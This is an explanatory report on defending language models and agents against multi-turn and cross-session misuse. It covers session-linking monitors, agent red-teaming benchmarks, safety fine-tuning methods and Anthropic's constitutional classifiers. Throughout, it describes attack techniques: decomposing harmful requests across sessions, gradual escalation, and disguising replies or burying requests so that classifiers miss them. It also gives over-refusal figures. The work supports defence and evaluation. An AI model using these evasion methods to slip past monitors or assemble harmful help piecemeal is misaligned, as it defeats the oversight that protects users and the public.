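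The researchers then compared detectors on 336 scenarios. A detector that judged each session separately caught 44.6% of the attacks, while Magnet, which keeps a record for each user, caught 75.0%. Magnet compares the model's output in each session with an expert-written list of the parts that a type of attack requires. It marks each part as present (1) or absent (0), then combines the sessions so that a part stays on the record once it has appeared. For the three parts of the desk, the record would be:

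(1, 0, 0) OR (0, 1, 0) OR (0, 0, 1) = (1, 1, 1)

Magnet flags the user when the combined record covers a set share of the parts listed for an attack. Harmless sessions in between don't erase earlier parts from the record, and a repeated part counts only once. Magnet's main weakness is that it can't detect an attack whose parts nobody has listed.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, kept a user's most suspicious prompts instead of a checklist. Their test used 50 difficult biology questions that safety-trained models tend to refuse. A weak model with no safeguards split each question into harmless-looking parts, sent them to a stronger model and assembled an answer from the replies. The researchers define the attacker's gain, or uplift, as

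uplift = success rate of the attack − success rate of the weak model alone

Against GPT-5, the best version of this attack succeeded 50.6% of the time, compared with 18.7% for the best ordinary jailbreak tested. Both could make at most twelve calls to GPT-5 per question. The comparison overstates the advantage of decomposition because the questions are multiple choice. The weak model can guess about a quarter of the answers correctly, while a jailbreak that GPT-5 refuses scores nothing. The uplift is therefore closer to 25 points than to 50.

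The measure of detection was AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one, so random guessing would score 0.5. Llama-3-70B scored 0.71 when it read single prompts and 0.86 when it could read up to 30 of the user's most suspicious ones. Keeping only the most recent prompts worked less well, because ordinary questions soon push the harmful ones off the list.

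All of this assumes that the attacker stays on one account. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built a monitor that looks for related activity across accounts. It scores each request for suspicion and groups it with similar requests from other users. When a group contains enough suspicious material, a language model reads the most suspicious requests together.

The researchers hid simulated attacks among 100 times as many harmless conversations. The monitor caught 65.8% of the attacks and wrongly refused something in 1.47% of the harmless conversations. At the same false-alarm rate, the best monitor that read each context separately caught 55%, so the improvement was useful but modest. The monitor added almost no delay to about 99% of the traffic.

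Six red-teamers then attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers reused variants of the same attack even when they switched user IDs. Linking sessions could therefore also help a business that mainly worries about repeated jailbreak attempts.

None of these experiments shows how common split attacks are. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) points out that measuring this would require private production logs, which its researchers did not have.

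### Testing an agent that uses tools

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes red-teaming a language model for harmful text from red-teaming an agent for harmful actions. To test the office assistant, the company would check which orders the assistant placed, regardless of what it wrote in the chat.

The assistant needs something to act on during the test, such as a simulated purchasing system that accepts orders and returns realistic confirmations and errors without buying anything. The simulation should behave enough like the real system that the assistant doesn't fail for reasons that would never arise in production.

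*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) describes STING, an automated test that uses simulated tools. The test covers 44 harmful scenarios, each with four versions of the prompt. One program plans up to ten strategies for each prompt, and another tries each strategy over at most ten turns. After every reply, two judges check whether the agent refused and whether it completed the current phase of the plan.

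The main score, from 0 to 100, gives partial credit for actions. Its checks include whether the agent used the right tools, in the right order and with suitable inputs. Talokar and colleagues compared STING with sending the original harmful prompt once:

| Model | Single prompt | STING, up to ten strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 35.1 | 72.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.2 | 61.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.9 | 50.9 |
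| GPT-5.1 | 24.3 | 34.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.0 | 32.3 |

The STING column records the best score from up to ten strategies, so some of the increase may come from having more tries. The five-point rise for Gemini is within the margin of error. But extra tries alone don't guarantee a higher score. X-Teaming, a multi-turn attack designed for chatbots, scored below the single prompt on all five models, even with five strategies and access to the same tools. A business that tests its agent with a chatbot attack could easily overestimate the agent's safety.

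#### Scoring actions as well as text

STING also reports an attack success rate, based on whether the judge rates every phase of the plan as complete. This rate can differ from the action score. Some agents answered from their own knowledge without using the tools, which could count as success but earned few points for actions. In some non-English runs, agents called the expected tools, but the results didn't achieve the attacker's goal.

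Testers should therefore report both scores and inspect the simulated system afterwards. The attack succeeded if the third desk order is in the system, even if the assistant says it refused to place it. If the assistant says it placed the order but the order is not in the system, the attacker got only a false confirmation.

#### Keeping a record of the whole run

To make these checks, the tester needs every message, tool call, input and result, along with any files the agent created or changed. *GreyZone* (2026) warns that an automated red-teaming service may see only part of what an agent does. A business that hires one should ask what counts as a success and what evidence the service can collect.

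Some existing tools support this kind of test. Microsoft's PyRIT runs multi-turn attacks and can score tool calls. The AI Security Institute's Inspect can run an agent with tools inside a sandbox, an environment closed off from other systems.

People should still review some of the runs that the automatic judge passed. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), annotators checked agents' screenshots, actions and reasoning for harm that the automatic judge had missed.

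#### Counting partial completion

An agent can do harm without finishing the task. If the office assistant places two of the three desk orders and then asks for a manager's approval, the employee has already spent $1,800, which is over the limit. A test that counts only complete desks would record this as a pass.

Isak and Dressman award one point for each part the attacker obtains and count an attack as successful once it earns 50% of the points. They acknowledge that this threshold and the equal weighting are conventions. A business can choose its own threshold and weights, as long as it does so before the test and reports the average score as well as the success rate. It should give more weight to parts that would do serious harm by themselves.

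Testers also need to count refusals separately from technical failures. An agent that tried to place a forbidden order but used the wrong product code isn't safe, and the next version may get the code right. Running a harmless version of each task shows whether the agent can do the work. Talokar and colleagues did this with three of their models, which scored between 76 and 79 on the harmless tasks in English. GPT-5.1's much lower score on the harmful tasks therefore isn't explained by inability.

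#### Isolating the test

The agent under test should have no live credentials, no real customer data and no route to outside systems. If it can send email, every address should belong to the testers. A simulated payment tool is not enough if the agent can also reach the real payment system through a browser.

The monitor's records need to be isolated too. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues gave their red-teamers separate copies of the monitor's memory, which they could reset without affecting the shared system. Otherwise, test attacks could end up in the evidence the monitor uses to judge real customers.

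Many test programs reset everything between conversations. To test an attack split across sessions, testers should clear the agent's memory but keep the monitor's records until the last session ends. If they clear both, the test uses a monitor that can't link sessions, even if the real one can.

### False alarms

An office manager furnishing a room for three new employees may place the same orders as an employee avoiding approval. A monitor that covers more activity will find more of these coincidences.

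Misuse is usually rare, so even a small error rate can make most flags false alarms. Suppose that 10 of a company's 10,000 accounts are misusing its assistant. A monitor catches 8 of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, or about 200 accounts, so only one flag in 26 is correct. Reviewers could probably handle 208 cases, but automatically blocking every flagged account would lock out about 200 honest users.

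Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues found a similar problem. When they set their user-level detector to catch 90% of the attacks, between 81% and 87% of its flags were wrong. Their table lists this as the false positive rate, which normally means the share of harmless cases that a detector flags, so a buyer who sees the term in a vendor's report should check which meaning applies. Their test was unusually hard because the harmless users were also asking about hazardous biology. Ordinary traffic to an office assistant should be easier to tell apart from an attack.

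*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) recommends measuring the share of attacks a monitor catches at a chosen false-positive rate. A business can choose that rate based on how many false alarms its reviewers can handle. If they can handle 20 a week from 10,000 active accounts, the monitor can wrongly flag about 0.2% of accounts each week. The business can then compare the share of attacks that different monitors catch at that rate.

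Blocking individual actions avoids some of the harm of blocking whole accounts, but it still causes false alarms. *StepGuard* (2026) checks each tool call before it runs. The paper reviews 575 of the system's mistakes, of which 307 were false alarms. In 79 of those, the agent had met something suspicious and handled it safely. Of the 268 missed cases, 17.5% involved risks that developed over several steps, so checking every step doesn't solve the problem of split tasks.

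### The privacy cost

To link sessions, a business has to keep information that it might otherwise delete, which may include employees' questions about an illness, a dispute with a manager or a job elsewhere. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* lists consent, retention, access and auditing among the problems to solve before deployment. It presents its detector as a way to select cases for review, not as a complete defence.

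The designs store different things. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues keep the prompts that look most suspicious, which may also be among the most private. The monitor by Brown, Bhargav and colleagues compares material from different users, so a reviewer investigating one account may read another person's conversation. Magnet could keep only its checklist after reading a session, which would take far less space and reveal less. But a record that links a named employee to parts of an attack is also sensitive, and the employee would struggle to challenge it without the original conversation.

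Monitoring request counts and times is less intrusive than monitoring text, because nobody has to read a conversation. GTG-1002's request rates were far beyond what a person could produce by hand, so a simple rate alarm might have caught activity like it. A patient attacker could stay below the limit, but the alarm takes few resources to run.

A business also needs to identify users to link their sessions. A company assistant with staff logins can do this reliably, but a public chatbot that requires no account can't unless the business tracks visitors, which may be hard to justify for a service that answers questions about opening hours. Attackers can also open several accounts, although payment or identity checks make this slower and more expensive.

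The company with the standing desk can apply the limit without monitoring conversations. Its purchasing system already has the orders and can check each employee's or department's monthly total against the limit. The office manager would still need an approval for the three new employees, but nobody would have to read her chats to find out why.

This works whenever the parts come together in something the business controls, such as a ledger or a code repository. Isak and Dressman contrast this with harm that leaves the system as pieces of text, which the attacker assembles elsewhere. The business then has no finished product to inspect, so linking conversations may be the only way to notice the attack. It makes sense to reserve this monitoring for assistants that could give serious help with something dangerous, and to set the retention period and access rules before switching it on.

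## Training a model on multi-turn attacks: XGuard-Train and MTSA

When an attacker wants text rather than goods, the business has no transaction to check, and the model's reply may be the last chance to stop the attack. A developer can train the model on conversations in which such attacks succeeded, so that it responds differently. Two studies from 2025 did this with small open models. In both, the training made multi-turn attacks much less successful, but it is less clear how well the improvement carries over to unfamiliar attacks.

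### Why refusing single prompts is not enough

Safety training usually shows a model harmful requests and rewards it for refusing them. If all those requests are single prompts, the model gets little practice with a final message such as "now put that in order", which is harmful or harmless depending on the earlier messages.

*AMT-X* (2026), a study of multi-turn red-teaming, links this to what earlier researchers called mismatched generalisation, in which a model's abilities extend to kinds of input that its safety training never covered. The model can follow a long conversation because it learned from long texts, but its refusal training may have used short prompts.

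Safety training also tends to be shallow. *ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that it mainly changes the first few tokens (words or parts of words) of a reply. The model learns to open with a refusal, but if the reply opens helpfully instead, the rest is much as it would have been without safety training. An attacker can use a conversation to make a helpful opening seem natural, for example by first asking several questions that deserve a helpful answer.

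### XGuard-Train: a refusal at the end of the conversation

*X-Teaming* (2025), which introduced the attack of the same name, also released XGuard-Train, a set of 30,695 training conversations averaging 5.1 turns. The researchers started with 10,000 harmful requests in 13 risk categories, made two to five attack plans for each, and ran the attacks on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3.

When an attack succeeded, a language model replaced the harmful answer to the attacker's last message with a safe one. The new reply had to explain the problem, refuse, and fit the rest of the conversation. The earlier replies stayed in the history, including any that had helped the attacker, so the model is trained to refuse even after a conversation has gone wrong.

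The researchers used LoRA fine-tuning, which adds a small set of trainable weights to a model and leaves the original ones unchanged. The standard training objective for this kind of data is

loss = −Σᵢ log *p*(*y*ᵢ | *H*, *y*₁, …, *y*ᵢ₋₁)

Here *H* is the conversation up to and including the attacker's last message, *y*ᵢ is the *i*-th token of the safe reply, and *p* is the probability the model gives to that token. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, which makes the safe reply more likely in that conversation.

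The team trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on 14,000 of the conversations, mixed with ordinary instructions. For comparison, it trained one version of each model on ordinary instructions alone and another with SafeMTData, an older set of safety conversations built with ActorAttack. The first two rows below are attack success rates, and the other three are scores on tests of general knowledge, maths and coding.

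| | Llama, ordinary data | Llama, SafeMTData | Llama, XGuard-Train | Qwen, ordinary data | Qwen, SafeMTData | Qwen, XGuard-Train |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-Teaming | 80.5% | 49.1% | 22.6% | 79.2% | 77.4% | 40.9% |
| ActorAttack | 44.0% | 8.9% | 18.9% | 21.4% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
| Knowledge (MMLU) | 65% | 65% | 65% | 74% | 73% | 74% |
| Maths (GSM8K) | 59% | 57% | 59% | 70% | 33% | 63% |
| Coding (HumanEval) | 40% | 40% | 36% | 63% | 59% | 58% |

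X-Teaming reports two sets of success rates for the same two Llama models. Its text gives 22.6% and 49.1%, but its results table gives 52.2% and 93.7%, with a note that those attacks used the full budget of 50 plans and ten turns. The 80.5% has no such note. The lower figures probably come from a smaller budget, which would make them the fair comparison with the 80.5%, although the paper doesn't confirm this. If that is right, a more persistent attacker more than doubled its success rate against the trained model, from 22.6% to 52.2%.

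All the XGuard-Train conversations came from X-Teaming, so the ActorAttack row is the better test of whether the training generalises. ActorAttack's success rate fell by 25 points on Llama but only three on Qwen. The percentages are consistent with a test of 159 goals, so the drop on Qwen is five goals and could easily be chance.

SafeMTData has the opposite weakness. Training on it nearly stopped ActorAttack, which was used to generate the data, but hardly affected X-Teaming on Qwen. The paper attributes this to over-optimising for one attack. XGuard-Train seems to have a milder version of the same problem, which the paper partly hides by averaging results over the two attacks.

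Llama's general ability held up well, apart from a four-point drop in coding. Qwen lost seven points in maths and five in coding. On Jailbreak Trigger, a set of single-prompt attacks, harmful replies rose from 10% to 18% on Llama but fell from 8.75% to 5.5% on Qwen. A team that trains on conversations should therefore keep running its single-prompt tests.

### MTSA: scoring an early reply by how the conversation ends

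XGuard-Train is a fixed set of conversations. *MTSA* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead alternates between training an attacker and training a target model, so each new set of attacks comes from conversations with a recent version of the target.

They started with the open model Zephyr-7B as the attacker and fine-tuned it on 100 example attacks. They then collected 2,073 harmful goals and 3,000 harmless prompts. In each of three rounds, they drew 600 goals and 1,000 harmless prompts, and the attacker talked to the target for up to five turns per goal. They then trained both the attacker and the target on the results. The targets were Zephyr-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat.

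The safe reply can replace a harmful answer from the target at any turn. In the first round, the team had the target rewrite such answers using a safety prompt, then continued from the new reply to see how the conversation ended. In later rounds, the target was safe enough to produce good alternatives without the rewriting step.

Guo and colleagues argue that training only on the last turn generalises poorly, because harm builds up over a conversation. Their objective therefore compares two replies at the same point by what happens afterwards. The paper's formula simplifies to

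loss = [ (1/η) × ( log( *p*(*r*) / *p*₀(*r*) ) − log( *p*(*r*′) / *p*₀(*r*′) ) ) − ( *R* − *R*′ ) ]²

The two replies are *r* and *r*′. The model gives each a probability *p*₀ before the training round and *p* after it. A separate model that weighs safety against helpfulness assigns the rewards *R* and *R*′ at the end of the two conversations that follow. The setting η controls how much a difference in reward can change the model being trained.

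Suppose the assistant could give either a general answer at turn two or a slightly too detailed one. The conversation ends with a reward of 0.9 after the general answer and 0.3 after the detailed one. With η set to 1, the loss reaches zero when the ratio of the general answer's probability to the detailed one's has grown to about 1.8 times (e⁰·⁶) its previous value. Training therefore favors the turn-two reply that keeps turn five safe, even if neither reply looked harmful when the model wrote it.

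| | Zephyr before | Zephyr after | Llama 2 before | Llama 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR of MTSA's final attacker | 74.5% | 23.5% | 50.5% | 24.0% |
| ASR on CoSafe (multi-turn) | 41.2% | 18.8% | 39.4% | 15.4% |
| ASR on BeaverTails (single-turn) | 24.5% | 11.5% | 21.5% | 10.4% |
| MT-Bench (conversation quality) | 6.76 | 6.78 | 5.64 | 5.57 |
| AlpacaEval (everyday requests) | 78.4 | 77.5 | 71.4 | 70.2 |

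The trained models became safer on both kinds of test and lost little general ability. On Zephyr, two attacks that the team had not trained on also succeeded less often. ActorAttack's success rate fell from 43.5% to 12.5%, and RedQueen's fell from 57.5% to 19.5%.

These two attacks are less novel than they sound. Guo and colleagues built their attacker by sorting existing multi-turn methods into categories, including role-play and decomposition. They describe ActorAttack as a method that splits a request into harmless-looking questions, so the target had probably been trained against differently worded attacks on the same weakness, even though ActorAttack itself was new to it.

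The 23.5% also comes from an attacker that was not trained against the final version of the target. In the published procedure, the attacker's last update used conversations from before the target's last update. The attacker still responds to each of the target's replies, but another round of training against the final target would have made the test harder and more informative.

The paper reports conflicting results on over-refusal. In the results table, Zephyr's error rate on XSTest, a set of safe prompts that look unsafe and unsafe prompts for contrast, falls from 0.283 to 0.231. But the text reports that wrongful refusals rose by 5.62%. The method needs about 20% more tokens in total than training on the last turn alone.

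### Stronger results in 2026

Ma and colleagues, from Microsoft Research and the University of California, Davis, tried to make use of shallow safety training. Since the opening of a reply largely determines the rest, they trained the model to first assess the user's intent, then commit to complying or refusing, and only then answer.

This makes training simpler because a program can read the decision. Each training conversation was built from a request already labeled harmful or harmless. The reward is 1 if the final decision matches that label and the model also gives an answer, and 0 otherwise. The rule requires an answer because a model could otherwise earn the full reward by writing "refuse" and stopping.

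The team mixed conversations from five multi-turn attacks with an equal number of harmless ones. It also trained models on the same data using versions of earlier methods, including MTSA's. In the table below, the first two rows for each model are safe rates, so higher is better. The third is the share of XSTest's safe prompts that the model wrongly refused.

| | Untrained | MTSA's training method | ShallowDefend |
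|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, average of five tests | 59.9% | 69.2% | 90.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, human attacks | 38.0% | 47.1% | 58.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, wrongful refusals | 10.0% | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, average of five tests | 46.1% | 84.8% | 93.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, human attacks | 22.3% | 70.9% | 75.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, wrongful refusals | 7.2% | 38.4% | 26.4% |

The trained Llama model was safe 98.8% of the time when the five attacks it had trained on were used with new harmful requests, but only 58.5% of the time on the human conversations that Scale AI released in 2024. This drop is the most important weakness, and it doesn't show in the average. Even 58.5% may be slightly high, since two of the five training attacks use tactics from the same Scale AI study. A second version, trained with a language model as the judge, reached 71.1%.

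The team also replayed fixed conversations, so the attackers could not respond to the new model. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested against adaptive attackers.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6, a production model, on attacks from an automated attacker that adapts. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how the attacker learned by competing against several defending models while they learned to resist it. This work mostly concerns prompt injection, and the results are OpenAI's own, but OpenAI's way of dividing the data is useful to anyone training a model. It trained on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested on the stronger half. It also held back one dataset from each area of use and everything involving agentic coding. On these, GPT-5.6 resisted between about 50% and 89% of the attacks. In a separate exercise where the attacker could try new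 injections against GPT-5.6, under 4% succeeded.

### A training cycle for a business

A business that can retrain its model can use these studies to build a cycle of its own. Suppose a clothing shop's assistant helps customers file refund claims, and the shop doesn't want it to help anyone write a false claim.

#### Collect failures and find the turn that should change

The shop collects successful attacks from red-teaming and, with suitable privacy controls, from its logs. It keeps the full conversations, and a reviewer marks where the assistant should have answered differently:

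| Turn | Customer | Assistant | Reviewer's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks how long the return period is | Gives the period | Fine |
| 2 | Asks what counts as a fault | Lists examples | Fine |
| 3 | Asks which faults staff never check | Lists them | Should have changed |
| 4 | Asks for a claim citing one of those faults, for a jacket with nothing wrong | Writes it | Harmful |

*Not All Turns Matter* similarly distinguishes the turns that prepare for the harm from the turn that does it, and writes a different kind of safe reply for each. Including the preparatory turns in training made both multi-turn and single-turn attacks succeed less often. At turn three, the shop's assistant could explain how to report a fault without saying what staff check. At turn four, it should refuse to write the claim.

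Ma and colleagues found that spreading a single reward score over every turn of a conversation, including the harmless openings, made their model less safe. That finding is compatible with having a reviewer pick out turn three, because the reviewer singles out one turn instead of scoring them all alike. The evidence favours correcting the turns that matter and leaving the others alone.

If the shop changes the reply at turn three, it can't keep turn four, because the customer wrote that message after seeing the old reply. It can end the example there or have an attacker continue from the new reply, as in MTSA. It should also keep a second example with the old turn three and a refusal at turn four, so that the model learns to recover from a mistake. The loss in that example should cover only the refusal, or the shop would also be training the model to repeat the bad reply.

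#### Add harmless conversations that look similar

An honest customer with a broken zip may ask the same first three questions as a dishonest one. If the training data contains only dishonest customers, the model may learn to refuse anyone who asks about faults. The shop also needs training conversations in which an honest customer asks those questions and the assistant helps file the claim.

The harmless half of the training data should resemble the attacks in subject as well as in length. Ma and colleagues matched their harmless conversations to the attacks in form and number of turns, but took them from a general chat collection, and wrongful refusals on Llama still doubled. Adding more of these conversations helped only slightly. Conversations closer to the boundary between harmless and harmful would probably have helped more, though the study didn't test this.

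#### Train, and compare more than one method

Supervised fine-tuning on corrected replies, as in XGuard-Train, is the simplest place to start, and more complicated methods don't reliably beat it. In the comparison by Ma and colleagues, simple fine-tuning gave a higher average safe rate than MTSA's method on Llama (75.9% against 69.2%) but a much lower one on Qwen (59.9% against 84.8%). The comparison used fixed data, so it left out MTSA's attacker, which improves during training. Even so, the best method probably depends on the model a business is training.

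#### Keep whole attack families out of training

A test set drawn at random from the same conversations as the training set would mostly measure whether the model recognises attacks like those it was trained on. Many teams would split their data this way, training on 80% and testing on the rest. Role-play attacks would then appear in both sets, often with the same persona and slightly different wording.

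A held-out attack family is one the team excludes entirely from training. In this invented example, the shop trains one model on a random 80% of the conversations. It then trains five more, leaving out a different family each time, and tests each model on the family excluded from its training.

| Attack family | ASR before training | ASR after, split by prompt | ASR after, family held out |
|---|---|---|---|
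| Role-play | 60% | 5% | 30% |
| Misdirection | 50% | 10% | 35% |
| Reframing after refusal | 40% | 5% | 15% |
| Decomposition | 50% | 10% | 45% |
| Gradual escalation | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Average | 50% | 8% | 33% |

When the data is split by prompt, the training seems to have stopped about five-sixths of the attacks that used to work. Among attack families the model hadn't trained on, it stopped about a third of the attacks that had worked. The last column also shows that training on the other four families did almost nothing to stop decomposition attacks, so the shop needs to train on decomposition examples or use a different safeguard.

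Training five extra models costs money, so a small team could hold out only the one or two families that worry it most. It should also keep all the attempts at one harmful goal together, in either the training set or the test set. Once it knows how well the training generalises, it can train the final model on every family, but it then needs new attacks to test that model. It also needs new attacks if it has used the held-out results several times to choose between versions.

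*CHASE* (2026), which also trains a defender on an attacker's output, shows why results should be reported separately for each attack. Harmfulness scores fell by an average of 43.2% across five attack methods not used in training, but by only 20% to 28% against PAIR, which rewrites its prompt after each refusal. Translation attacks became slightly more effective on one test set.

#### Attack the new model from scratch

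Testing with old attacks shows whether the training fixed known failures, but not how hard it is to find new ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks get past defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injections.

The last test therefore lets an attacker search the retrained model for new weaknesses. The shop should use the same attack budget and judge for the old and new models. If old attacks now succeed 8% of the time but a fresh search succeeds as often as before, the training has only taught the model to recognise the old attacks. If the search takes many more messages or finds fewer failures, the improvement is more likely to be real. The shop then starts the cycle again with any new failures.

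An automated attacker should preferably learn between rounds too. In OpenAI's experiments, defenders trained against an attacker that kept learning were more robust than those trained against a fixed one. However, when the attacker trained against only one defender, it often ended up using a narrow set of tactics.

*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) also trains the attacker and defender together, because defences built on fixed data fall behind attackers who change their methods. *DACE* (2026) adds a reward for varied attacks. On automated attacks that neither had trained on, its defenders beat MAGIC's by an average of 4.3 to 11.3 points, depending on the model. Variety in the training attacks may therefore matter as much as quantity.

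### What safer replies can cost

*TRACE* notes that safety fine-tuning often reduces general ability and increases over-refusal. The studies above support this to different degrees, though some of their tests could easily miss these effects.

Ma and colleagues report almost no change on six general benchmarks. But they ran those tests outside the chat format, and they point out that safety training barely affects scores obtained this way. In chat, the quality of Llama's conversations fell from 6.20 to 5.86 out of ten. A business should test the finished product on its own tasks. The shop, for example, would check whether the assistant still files an honest claim correctly.

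Tests of over-refusal can also be too easy. *CHASE* reports no wrongful refusals on 100 harmless prompts, but those prompts came from a general instruction set, and few ordinary requests resemble an attack. XSTest is harder because its safe prompts resemble unsafe ones. A ten-point rise in wrongful refusals on XSTest therefore applies only to conversations that resemble an attack, not to all conversations. If the shop has 50,000 conversations a month and 2% of them resemble an attack, the rise means about 100 more wrongful refusals a month.

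Whether that is acceptable depends on the harm avoided. Stopping a few false claims may not justify making a hundred customers phone about a broken zip, especially if staff check large refunds anyway. Inconveniencing that many people would be easier to accept in a service that could otherwise give serious help with a weapon.

### Retest every fine-tuned version

Most businesses fine-tune a model for other reasons, such as teaching it product names or a house style. This can weaken its safeguards even if the training data contains nothing harmful. Qi and colleagues, cited by Ma and colleagues, found this effect and linked it to changes in the first few tokens of a reply. A business that trains on thousands of cheerful, helpful answers may be teaching its model to open every reply that way, including those that should begin with a refusal.

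Safety training doesn't guarantee an improvement either. The X-Teaming researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on SafeMTData, and their attack then succeeded 91.8% of the time, compared with 85.5% on the original model. The increase is small enough that it could be due to chance, but the training clearly didn't help against that attack. ActorAttack succeeded only 21.4% of the time on the same fine-tuned model, so a team that tested with ActorAttack alone would have thought the model fairly safe.

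A vendor's safety results therefore apply to the version the vendor tested. After any fine-tuning, even through the vendor's own service, the business should repeat its single-turn, multi-turn and over-refusal tests and compare the results with those from just before the change. It should also keep the previous version available in case the new one does worse.

### If the business can't change the weights

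A business that only has access to a vendor's model can still do most of the cycle. It can collect failures, label the turns, build the harmless look-alikes and send the failures to the vendor. It can then use the whole set to check each new version before switching to it. It should withhold one attack family from the vendor, because a model trained on every example will do well on them whether or not it has improved more broadly.

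A business can also change the system prompt. Ma and colleagues tested their instructions to assess, decide and respond on models they had not trained. On Qwen, the average safe rate rose from 46.1% to 71.8%, about half the improvement they got when they combined the instructions with training, but wrongful refusals on XSTest doubled from 7.2% to 14.8%. On Llama, the safe rate rose only from 59.9% to 66.3%, and a slightly different version of the prompt made almost no difference. A prompt like this is easy to try, but the business has to test it on its own model and hide the assessment from customers.

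The labelled conversations can also help train or test a separate classifier, which doesn't require access to the main model's weights. For the clothing shop, the cheapest fix may be to stop giving the assistant information about which faults staff check, since attackers can't extract information the model was never given.

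## Classifiers that read the whole conversation: Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

A classifier trained only on the clothing shop's own labelled conversations would learn only from attacks the shop had already found. Anthropic instead writes a list of allowed and forbidden content and has a language model generate training examples for everything on it. It published the first system of this kind in January 2025 and, a year later, a successor that needs much less compute.

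### From a list of rules to training data

Anthropic calls the list a constitution. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) gives an example that forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals but allows explanations of high-school chemistry and common medications. The allowed categories are needed to limit refusals of harmless requests. The shop's constitution might forbid writing a claim for a fault the customer has admitted doesn't exist, but allow explaining what counts as a fault.

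A language model without safety training writes requests for each category, then harmful and harmless replies to them. A second model removes accidental refusals. Software then translates and paraphrases the examples and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks. The researchers also have a model invent new attacks, some spread over several turns. They add ordinary harmless requests to reduce false alarms.

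Anthropic trains two classifiers on this data. The input classifier reads the user's request. The output classifier reads only the reply and estimates, after every token, how likely the complete reply is to be harmful. Once the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the reply off.

By the time a reply is stopped, the user has already seen the beginning. In a test with 10,000 generated attacks, Sharma and colleagues found that the visible part was harmful in 117 cases, or about 1.2%. Testers should therefore judge what the user saw before the reply stopped.

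### The first system and the public challenge

The 2025 results come from two versions of the system, and summaries often run them together.

| | Prototype | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Attackers | 183 active participants, over 3,000 hours | 10,000 generated prompts |
| Result | No universal jailbreak | ASR of 4.4%, against 86% without classifiers |
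| Refusals | About 44% of ordinary traffic | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers |
| Extra computing cost | High | 23.7% |

The version that withstood thousands of hours of human attack was too strict to sell, and the practical version had been tested only against automated attacks. The 0.38-point increase amounts to 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000 and is not statistically significant.

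Participants attacking the prototype could earn up to $15,000 if they used one technique to get answers to ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. None of the 113 reports contained qualifying answers to all ten questions, but nine contained them for more than six. The programmer Simon Willison objected to requiring all ten, since a technique that works on some of the questions also exposes a gap. Sharma and colleagues reply in part that the best reports mostly exploited the grading, either with questions reworded until they were nearly harmless or with very long answers. Willison's objection still matters for most businesses, because a fraudster may need only one answer.

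In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a system guarding against chemical-weapons questions. According to Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which shares the paper's title, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

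The challenge was easier than a real attack because an automatic grader told participants whether each answer was good enough, and Anthropic didn't update the classifiers during the week. Even so, people found what the automated test had missed. None of the techniques generated for that test had worked on all ten of its questions.

### Why the reply has to be read with the request

The reply "Yes, the second one, but use twice as much" could be about flour or something dangerous, and a classifier that reads only replies can't distinguish the two.

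*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses of the older system that come from this separation. An attacker can scatter a harmful request among harmless-looking material so that the input classifier doesn't recognise it, or get the model to disguise its answer so that the output classifier misses it. Testers can look for requests that redefine ordinary words and for replies that make little sense without the request.

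Disguising a model's answers can make them less accurate. Under two attacks that did this, Claude Opus 4's score on a test of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. A red team should therefore check whether a disguised answer is correct as well as whether the model gave one. The difference between the two scores also suggests that a better disguise would reduce accuracy less.

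The researchers replaced the separate classifiers with an exchange classifier. It assesses the request first, then judges each new piece of the reply together with the conversation before it as the model writes. They didn't need special training data because their existing input classifier also worked well in this role. The exchange classifier covers only one conversation, so it doesn't address tasks split across sessions.

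### A cheap check before a costly one

The exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run than the old pair, since a larger model now read the replies too. To bring the cost down, the researchers put a smaller classifier in front of it. The small one reads everything and passes on only suspicious exchanges, for a total cost of

cost = *c*₁ + *f* × *c*₂

where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the costs of the two classifiers and *f* is the share of traffic passed on. The first classifier cost about a third as much as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic, so the pair cost roughly 0.33 + 0.10, or 43% of what it would cost to run the larger one on everything.

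In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, which reads the internal activity of the model that is writing the answer. At each token *t* it calculates a score

*z*ₜ = *w* · *a*ₜ + *b*

from the activity *a*ₜ, using weights *w* and a constant *b* learned in training. The model has to compute *a*ₜ anyway, so the probe adds almost nothing to the cost. During training, the researchers averaged the score over 16 tokens so that one odd word wouldn't condemn a whole reply. They also gave more weight to the points where the probe was most confident of harm. Otherwise a harmless opening that later turned harmful would have taught the probe to distrust all similar openings.

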